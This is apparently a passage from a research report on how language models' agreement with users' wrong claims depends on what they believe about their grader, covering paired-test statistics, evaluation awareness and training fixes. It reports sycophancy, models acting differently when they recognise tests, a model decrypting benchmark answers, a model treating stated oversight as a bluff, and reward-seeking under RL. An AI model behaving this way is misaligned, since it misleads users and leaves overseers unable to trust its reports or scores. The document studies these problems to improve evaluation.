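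Agreement is the share of replies that give the user's wrong answer. The version without a user claim shows how often the model gives that answer anyway. For the bakery plan, the measure is how much the model's stance differs between a confident baker and a doubtful one.

### A worked example with 500 questions

Suppose a researcher asks a model each of 500 factual questions twice, once with the key notice and once with the no-key notice. Both versions of a question include the same wrong claim from the user. The table sorts the questions by what the model did under each notice. All the numbers are invented.

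| | Agrees, key notice | Doesn't agree, key notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, no-key notice | 40 | 70 | 110 (22%) |
| Doesn't agree, no-key notice | 30 | 360 | 390 |
| Total | 70 (14%) | 430 | 500 |

The model agrees with the wrong claim on 22% of questions without the key and 14% with it. Only the 100 questions on which its behavior changed affect the difference:

difference = (*b* − *c*)/*n* = (70 − 30)/500 = 0.08

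Here *b* is the number of questions on which the model agreed only without the key, *c* is the number on which it agreed only with it, and *n* is the total. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions, is

√[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*]/*n* = √(100 − 3.2)/500 ≈ 0.020

The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 12 percentage points, which is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the notices made no difference, the 100 changes should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 70 to 30 would occur less than once in 10,000 experiments.

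Many of the changes may have nothing to do with the notice, because a model's output is usually partly random. Running the key notice twice would show how often the answer changes by chance. Such changes occur equally often in both directions, so they widen the interval without creating a difference.

### What the irrelevant notice adds

The 8-point difference doesn't show which notice moved the model. The irrelevant notice provides a point of comparison.

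| Agreement under the irrelevant notice | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| 22% | The key notice lowers agreement |
| 14% | The no-key notice raises agreement |
| 18% | Each notice moves agreement by about 4 points |
| 30% | Both notices lower agreement, the key notice more |

If agreement under the irrelevant notice is 22%, a test that mentions a key makes the model look less sycophantic than it normally is. If it is 14%, the model behaves normally when it reads about a key and becomes more sycophantic only when the prompt states that the grader lacks one. Agreement of 30% would suggest that any mention of reference answers makes the model more careful, perhaps because the prompt then looks more like an exam.

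Telling these cases apart takes more data than finding the original difference. If agreement were 18% under the irrelevant notice and 22% under the no-key notice, again with 100 changed answers, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 0 to 8 points. Using four times as many questions would halve the width of that interval.

The irrelevant notice may not show how the model normally answers, because it still comes with a reviewer and a scoring rule, which ordinary requests don't have. A fourth version of the prompt, with no mention of grading, would show how much the model's answers with the irrelevant notice differ from its answers in everyday use.

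### Why the wording needs testing too

Adding "verify independently" to every prompt to make the test fairer is risky, as Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) show in *AfriSyCo*. They tested seven open-weight models on multiple-choice questions in six African languages. After a model answered correctly, an English follow-up named a wrong option, either as a possibility or as the correct answer. Half of the follow-ups also asked the model to verify independently. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong option.

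| Wrong option presented as | No request to verify | Request to verify |
|---|---|---|
| A possibility | 54.1% | 26.8% |
| The correct answer | 74.7% | 67.0% |

On average, the request lowered switching by 17.4 percentage points. But it helped much less when the follow-up asserted that the wrong option was correct, so the extra effect of assertion rose from 20.5 points without the request to 40.2 points with it. The increase also appears in the odds of switching, which assertion multiplied by about 2.5 without the request and 5.5 with it.

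Adding the request to every prompt would therefore change the size of the effect under study as well as the overall rate of agreement. The notice about the grader might similarly interact with a user's claim, for instance by affecting answers only when the user sounds certain. Researchers should test tentative and confident claims separately instead of averaging over them.

The wording of the follow-up also mattered a great deal. The effect of assertion was 42.5 points with one set of phrases, 28.5 with another and 20.1 with a third. In one test of Qwen3-8B in Twi, a paraphrase cut switching from 70.8% to 4.2%. Moon found similar changes in abstention. *SyPS* (2026) includes such variation in its measurement by scoring replies to several versions of a prompt against replies to a neutral one. The versions include a plea for reassurance and an instruction to judge independently.

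Different wordings of one question are not independent questions. Awuni and colleagues had 1,415 observations but only 100 questions, so they calculated their interval by resampling whole questions, keeping each question's results across models and languages together. The average effect of assertion was 30.4 points, with an interval of 28.4 to 32.3. When they also resampled the three sets of phrases, the interval widened to between 20.7 and 42.0. They treat the wider interval only as a rough check, because three sets of phrases are too few to represent all possible wordings. In the invented experiment, the interval of 4 to 12 points would likewise apply only to the wording the researcher used.

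### When the model recognizes a test

Models may recognize that they are being tested whatever the notice contains. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of this in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt presented the task as coming from a real user and the other as coming from an evaluator. They tested the probe on questions from an honesty benchmark and on real conversations with ChatGPT. Given one prompt of each kind, it correctly identified which was the benchmark question more than 70% of the time at the best layer (stage of processing) of every model, compared with 50% for guessing, but at some layers it did worse than guessing.

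The models rarely mentioned being tested. An LLM judge found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. The probe's reading of a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no stronger than with a random direction.

How often models appear to notice a test depends on the judge's instructions. The same judge flagged 3% to 6% of outputs from the assistant-trained OLMo 3 checkpoints under a stricter scoring guide and 57% to 67% under a looser one. Heidari and colleagues read 80 outputs that only the looser guide rated highly and found explicit references to a test in four. Most of the others contained reasoning about an assigned role or the instructions. Researchers who discard replies that mention a test should therefore publish the judge's instructions, and shouldn't assume that the remaining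 replies come from a model that noticed nothing.

The layout of the questions could also affect the results. The standard probe in Devbunova's study flagged 98.8% of benchmark questions as tests but none of the test prompts written as conversation. In the grader experiment, all three notices would accompany questions in the same layout, so layout alone couldn't produce a difference between them, but it could hide one. A model that sees four lettered options might assume that an answer key exists and ignore a notice to the contrary. Researchers could guard against this by also asking each question casually, as a parent might after arguing with a child about which planet is heavier.

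Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. Heidari and colleagues' review describes a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) that compared models' own responses and also inserted reasoning into their chains of thought. The study found that stated awareness of a test had only a limited causal effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved on benchmarks.

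The same review describes contrary results. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that stated awareness of being tested made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark, and Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning about being evaluated made covert actions less common. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer without mentioning that they were being tested, so such an effect doesn't require stated awareness.

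These conflicting results come from different models and tests, and the evidence for an effect comes from safety tests. Another study in the review found that models were more sensitive to safety evaluations than to capability evaluations, so a question about planets might prompt less of this behavior. None of the results shows whether a model that already knows it is being tested treats a grader who has an answer key differently from a grader who doesn't.

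A notice about an answer key might also lead a model that can use tools to look for the key. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions, Claude Opus 4.6 twice worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. It made 16 other attempts across the 1,266 problems. The grader experiment should therefore give the model no web access and no files that contain the key.

### When a score predicts behavior without a key

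If a benchmark's prompts made it clear that the grader had an answer key, the benchmark would put the invented model's rate of agreement with wrong claims at 14%. If the rate were 22% for users who can't check its answers, it would be more than one and a half times the benchmark's figure. The benchmark could also rank models in the wrong order. A second model that agreed with 17% of wrong claims in both situations would look worse on the benchmark but would be better for those users. If every model's rate rose by the same 8 points, the ranking would still be correct even though the rates were wrong.

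If a model behaves the same under all three notices on the same items, its score on questions with an answer key is a better guide to its performance on other tasks, provided those tasks resemble the test. A model that ignores the notices on questions about planets might still respond to them on business plans, where it is less certain and has more room to please the user. The experiment's open-ended tasks would test this, but only for the kinds of task the researchers include.

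It also matters how much of the desired behavior the key covers. *Demand characteristics: a threat model for reward seeking*, a forum post from March 2026, argues that a model gains by reasoning about the grading instead of the task when the grader can't tell real competence from its appearance. If the grading perfectly captures the intended behavior, the model gains nothing extra this way. A key for the planet question needs to contain only "Neptune". But a reply about the bakery could satisfy the accountant's note by mentioning the rent and still flatter the baker about everything else.

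To show that a score carries over, researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference between the notices they would tolerate, such as 3 percentage points, and then check that the whole interval lies within that limit. Finding no clear difference isn't enough, because the interval may still extend past the limit. With 500 questions and 100 changed answers, even an observed difference of zero would have an interval of about 4 points either way. With 2,000 questions and 400 changed answers, the interval would be about 2 points either way, which is within the limit.

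### What an evaluation report should disclose

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge, publishes its prompt and grading method. The prompt instructs the model to answer only if it is confident and to treat abstaining as better than a wrong answer. An LLM judge compares each reply with a reference answer and labels it correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Because the prompt is published, readers can tell that the abstention rates were measured with an explicit invitation to abstain, which most users never give.

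Other evaluation reports should also print the whole prompt, including every sentence about graders, points and abstention. They should state whether the grader had reference answers, who wrote those answers, and whether the model had tools that could have found them. Results for each wording are more informative than an average alone. It would also help to repeat part of the test without mentioning grading and publish both sets of figures.

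Developers could also report which kinds of questions were graded against an answer key during training, which outside evaluators usually can't find out. The model may have learned to treat those kinds of questions as checkable, and could still do so when the notice describes a reviewer without the answers.

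## Methods that could reduce the dependence

A method can improve a model's scores and still make it more dependent on its grader. The invented model in the paired test agreed with 14% of users' wrong claims under the key notice and 22% under the no-key notice. Suppose training against sycophancy cuts these rates to 4% and 20%. Both rates are lower, but the gap between them has doubled from 8 to 16 percentage points. A method reduces the dependence only if it makes the model behave more similarly across graders. Researchers do not seem to have published a comparison across graders for any of the main candidate methods, so the evidence mostly concerns accuracy, calibration and resistance to hints.

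### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Right-or-wrong marking gives a model no reason to report its confidence accurately. A *proper scoring rule* provides one, because the model gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. One example is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1, a wrong one counts as 0, and lower scores are better.

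Suppose a model is 70% sure of Neptune and reports a confidence of *q*. Its penalty is (1 − *q*)² if Neptune is correct and *q*² if it is not, so

expected penalty = 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*² = (*q* − 0.7)² + 0.21

Only the first term depends on the report, and that term is zero when *q* is 0.7. Reporting 50% or 90% raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.25, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30.

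With this score alone, a model could answer "Mars", report 0% confidence and avoid any penalty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* prevents this by giving one point for a correct answer and then subtracting the Brier penalty. If a model has probability *p* of being right and reports *p* as its confidence, its expected score is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². That is 0.49 for Neptune, 0.09 for Uranus and 0 for Mars, so the best reply is the most likely answer, with its probability of being right as the confidence.

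The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, but it would not work here because its penalty has no upper limit. If a model were 60% sure of Neptune and gave that answer, its expected score would be 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07. It would score higher by answering "Mars" with 0% confidence.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They then tested it on the same kind of question and on six other datasets. *Calibration error* is the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups of answers with similar confidence.

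| Training reward | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier reward almost eliminated the calibration error on the training task with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks it halved the original error, but confidence and accuracy still differed by about 21 points.

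Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward of 2*q* − *q*² for a correct answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. This is the same formula, since 1 − (1 − *q*)² = 2*q* − *q*². Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. By their count, the share of errors that were strongly overconfident fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

They also trained a model to write a marker for uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning. A correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If *p* is the model's confidence that its answer is correct, using the marker raises the expected score when 3.5*p* is greater than 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or when *p* is below about 57%. Across six datasets, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy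 also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%. Some of that gain may come from formatting, because the share of replies that ended with the required answer line rose from 59% to almost 100%.

Both methods need correct answers during training. If a developer applied the same formula with a grader that had no key, the model would learn to report the chance that the grader approves its answer, rather than the chance that the answer is right. In the original planet example, the grader without a key approves "Uranus" 70% of the time, so the model would score best by replying "Uranus, 70% sure", even if it gave Uranus only a 30% chance of being right. Using this reward with both kinds of grader could make the dependence worse.

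Neither study varied what the model was told about its grader, so neither shows whether a model that learned calibration from questions with an answer key stays calibrated when told that nobody has one.

### Learning when to abstain

Models often follow stated confidence thresholds poorly. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues tested whether training could fix this. They trained Qwen3-14B with RL on TriviaQA questions at thresholds of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. At a requested threshold *t*, a correct answer earned 1 − *t*, a wrong answer lost *t* and "I don't know" earned nothing. They then tested the model at 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used in training.

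They compared RL with two systems that leave the answering model unchanged and decide whether to release each answer. One, a filter, works like Moon's program and uses the original model's own adjusted estimate of how likely the answer is to be true. The other, a *selector*, is an adapted copy of the model trained on 8,000 marked answers to predict whether an answer is correct. The table shows results averaged over both test thresholds, including scores on a second dataset, NQ-Open.

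| Method | Score, TriviaQA | Questions answered | Wrong, of those answered | Score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | −0.14 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.28 |
| RL, penalty follows the threshold | 0.01 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.02 |
| RL, penalty fixed at 0.75 | −0.03 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.08 |
| Filter | 0.02 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.03 |
| Selector | 0.04 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.01 |

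The selector clearly beat the filter on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, every method scored below the zero that a model would earn by always abstaining.

The RL models became more cautious than the original model, but not noticeably better at using the threshold. When the requested threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the model trained with a penalty that followed the threshold answered 2.0 percentage points fewer questions, and the model trained with a fixed penalty answered 2.2 points fewer. Which of the two scored higher overall varied across three training runs, so that comparison was inconclusive.

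Terven and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm may contribute, because it compares each reply with other replies to the same question. If all the replies are answers, a correct one scores (1 − *t*) − (−*t*) = 1 point more than a wrong one, whatever the threshold *t* is. The model can therefore learn from the threshold directly only when it abstains in some replies and answers in others.

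The selector, like other thresholds applied outside the model, should limit the effect of the model's beliefs about its grader, though the study did not test this. The selector's only inputs are the question and the proposed answer, so a notice about the grader could affect its decision only by changing the answer.

The selector also learns the errors in its answer key. Its training labels came from exact matching against a list of accepted answers, so it predicts whether the list will accept a reply, even where the list is wrong. When an annotator reviewed 150 test replies with help from ChatGPT, 40 that exact matching had marked wrong were correct. The sample was not random, so the true error rate could be quite different.

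### Training for the same answer with and without a cue

Consistency training teaches a model to ignore a cue. In the simplest version, the model first answers a question without the cue. The developer then adds the cue, such as "I believe the answer is B", and trains the model to give its original answer. Other versions match the model's internal activity on the two prompts instead of its words. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) found that both approaches reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash about equally well.

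This method seems well suited to notices about graders, because it needs no correct answers. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a general form for it:

training objective = ordinary objective + *λ* × consistency

Here consistency is 0 if the replies to two related prompts agree and −1 if they don't, and *λ* sets its weight. For a grader test, the two prompts would contain the same question with different notices about the answer key. The ordinary objective must stay in the formula because a model that always said "I don't know" would be perfectly consistent.

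The developer would also have to choose which reply the model should learn to repeat. Training it to repeat the answer it gives a grader with a key would probably reduce flattery, but training it to repeat the answer it gives a grader without one could spread the flattery. Pres and colleagues cite an experiment by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training amplified sycophancy in models that researchers had built to study the problem.

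*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what such training teaches. Gupta, Zhang and Jin trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with four versions of the method, always placing the cue before the question. All four made the models less likely to follow wrong suggestions of the kind used in training, but helped less with other kinds of cue.

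The models also became less likely to follow correct suggestions. On questions they got wrong unaided, this drop ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong suggestions. That is a serious drawback when a user offers useful information. It matters less for a notice about the grader's key, because such a notice doesn't suggest an answer.

The effect was also weaker when the cue appeared elsewhere in the prompt. When it came at the end, the two methods that match internal activity reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions by less than a tenth. The simple version made Llama follow them more often than it had before training.

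Gupta and colleagues then examined a few attention heads, components that move information from one part of a text to another. These heads were already known to carry suggestions to the answer. Resetting them to their state without the cue corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused, compared with at most 12% for random heads. The training had weakened the cue's effect, but the cue still acted through the same mechanism.

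Therefore, a model trained to ignore "The reviewer has no reference answers to hand" at the top of a prompt might still react to the same sentence at the bottom, or to a chat layout that implies the same thing. None of these experiments used notices about graders.

### Rewarding a separate admission

In OpenAI's "confessions" method, the model answers as usual, then writes a separate report stating whether it did what the user asked. Training rewards the report separately for honesty, so admitting a shortcut doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. In the expense audit from Claude Opus 5's training, the model could have used such a report to disclose the double-counted receipt.

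Separating the rewards removes one reason to hide a fault, but a grader still has to judge whether the report is honest. If that grader can't check the work, a convincing denial may score as well as the truth, so the model's honesty could still depend on what the grader can check.

Dependence on the grader is easier to check than most faults because a developer can change the notice about the grader and run the model again. Pres and colleagues propose rewarding models whose descriptions of themselves match their behavior. A developer could ask a model whether it would have answered differently if the grader had an answer key, then rerun it with that notice to check. The developer doesn't need to know the correct answer to the original question. However, a model could earn the full reward by accurately reporting that its answers depend on the grader, without becoming any less dependent.

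### Scoring answers against other answers

For the bakery plan, there may be no answer key available to train with. *Peer prediction* scores a report by how it relates to other reports on the same question. Suppose two models separately judge whether many plans are sound. Half the plans are sound, and each model is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If both report what they think, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of plans.

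Rewarding the models just for agreeing would fail, since they could both call every plan sound. One remedy is to subtract from the reward the rate at which one model's verdict on a plan matches the other's verdict on a *different* plan. Agreement is then rewarded only if it reflects something about the particular plan. The table adds a case in which both models base their verdicts on the baker's mood, assuming that half the bakers are confident and that confidence is unrelated to quality.

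| What both models report | Agreement, same plan | Agreement, different plans | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own assessment | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| "Sound" every time | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Sound" if the baker is confident | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Flattering the baker earns almost three times as much as honest assessment. The method rewards whatever the models have in common, accurate or not.

A developer could hide the baker's message from the second model. If the second model then reports its own assessment, the first model earns 0.18 for reporting its own and nothing for following the baker's mood. This works only for influences that the developer can identify and remove. Two models that learned from similar data might both overlook high rents, and their shared mistake would look like agreement about the plan. The calculation also doesn't show whether a model trained this way would treat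 other graders the same way.

### Changing how evaluations score and report

Evaluators can reduce what a model gains from guessing who the grader is, for example by checking a random sample of replies against an answer key later, once someone has had time to produce one. In the bakery example, the key might be an accountant's review or the first year's accounts.

The effect of these checks on the score matters more than their frequency. If each later check replaces the first score, the score-maximizer in the original planet example answers Neptune only when evaluators check more than two thirds of its replies.

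Penalizing wrong answers found in a check lowers that share, but if evaluators check 10% of replies, the penalty would have to exceed 17 points, and at that level the noncommittal reply scores best. Ignoring the first score and counting only the checked replies is simpler. Neptune then averages 0.6 points per checked reply and Uranus 0.4, no matter how few replies evaluators check. The result is noisier, though, because most replies no longer count.

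The answers to be checked have to be chosen at random, because in Cheng and Reshidi's model, checking surprising answers more often gives the answerer a reason to lean towards what the user expects. The checks also have to happen, not just be announced, because a late checkpoint of o3 sometimes dismissed stated oversight as a bluff.

In training, developers could randomize what they tell a model about whether the grader has an answer key. If the model were told "no key" equally often when the grader had one and when it didn't, it would gain nothing by acting on the notice. But it would also learn that such notices are unreliable, and might disbelieve a true one later. It could still infer from the type of question whether the grader has a key.

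Evaluators should also publish results for each notice separately. In the invented example of training against sycophancy, average agreement falls from 18% to 12%, an apparent improvement, but the gap between graders grows. Readers can see that growth only from the separate rates, measured with the same questions in a paired test.

### Learning a better picture of the grader

The main objection to the training methods is that they may teach a model more about graders instead of making its answers depend less on what it believes about them. A model rewarded for consistency across ten notices could pass the same tests whether it learned to ignore all notices or learned that prompts with such notices come from developers who reward consistency.

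Training on a wider range of notices and tasks, the obvious remedy, might strengthen the dependence. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. It predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

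Training on more kinds of task could favor a habit of working out what the grader wants over rules that work for only one kind. If 10,000 practice attempts are divided evenly among 10 kinds of task, a model gets 1,000 attempts to learn a rule that works for only one of them. If they are divided among 1,000 kinds, it gets 10. The habit could benefit from all 10,000 attempts in both cases, if practice on one task carries over to the others.

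*Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post, reached a similar conclusion with a toy model. There, more diverse training made reward-seeking more likely if reward-seeking helped on average and transferred between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills did. The post calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that improving at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help a model that does think about it. One commenter objected that the toy model leaves out the extra effort of reasoning about reward. Training might not favor such reasoning if it only adds to skills that the trained model needs anyway. The commenter also noted that arithmetic generalizes well without being reward-seeking, so diverse training could strengthen harmless general skills too.

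Even a rare habit can spread if it pays. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a rule for how much a behavior's weight in the model grows with each batch of training:

growth = constant × share of attempts that show the behavior × average advantage in reward

By this rule, a habit that appears in 2% of attempts with an advantage of 0.5 initially grows as fast as one that appears in 10% of attempts with an advantage of 0.1. A related equation predicted how much rewards would rise across 318 training runs, with a correlation of 0.79. If the rule also holds for reasoning about graders, starting with a model that rarely does it would only delay the problem, while scoring that gives it no advantage would stop training from reinforcing it. This is a reason to prefer mixed notices and random checks over training that penalizes only the visible signs.

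Apollo Research published the framework on December 3, 2026, and no reply seems to have appeared yet. A day later, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported a failed attempt to reproduce Højmark and colleagues' results on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL with checkable answers. The result suggests that such training doesn't always produce reward-seeking. It doesn't test the prediction about variety, and the lack of a gap could also mean that the model didn't adopt the implanted beliefs.

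Developers could check for the problem by withholding some signs of the grader from training. They might train with written notices, then test with clues the model has to notice for itself, such as a folder of automatic tests, or with beliefs implanted through documents. If the gap between graders disappeared when the model saw notices but remained in the other cases, the model would have learned to handle the notices while still adapting to its grader.
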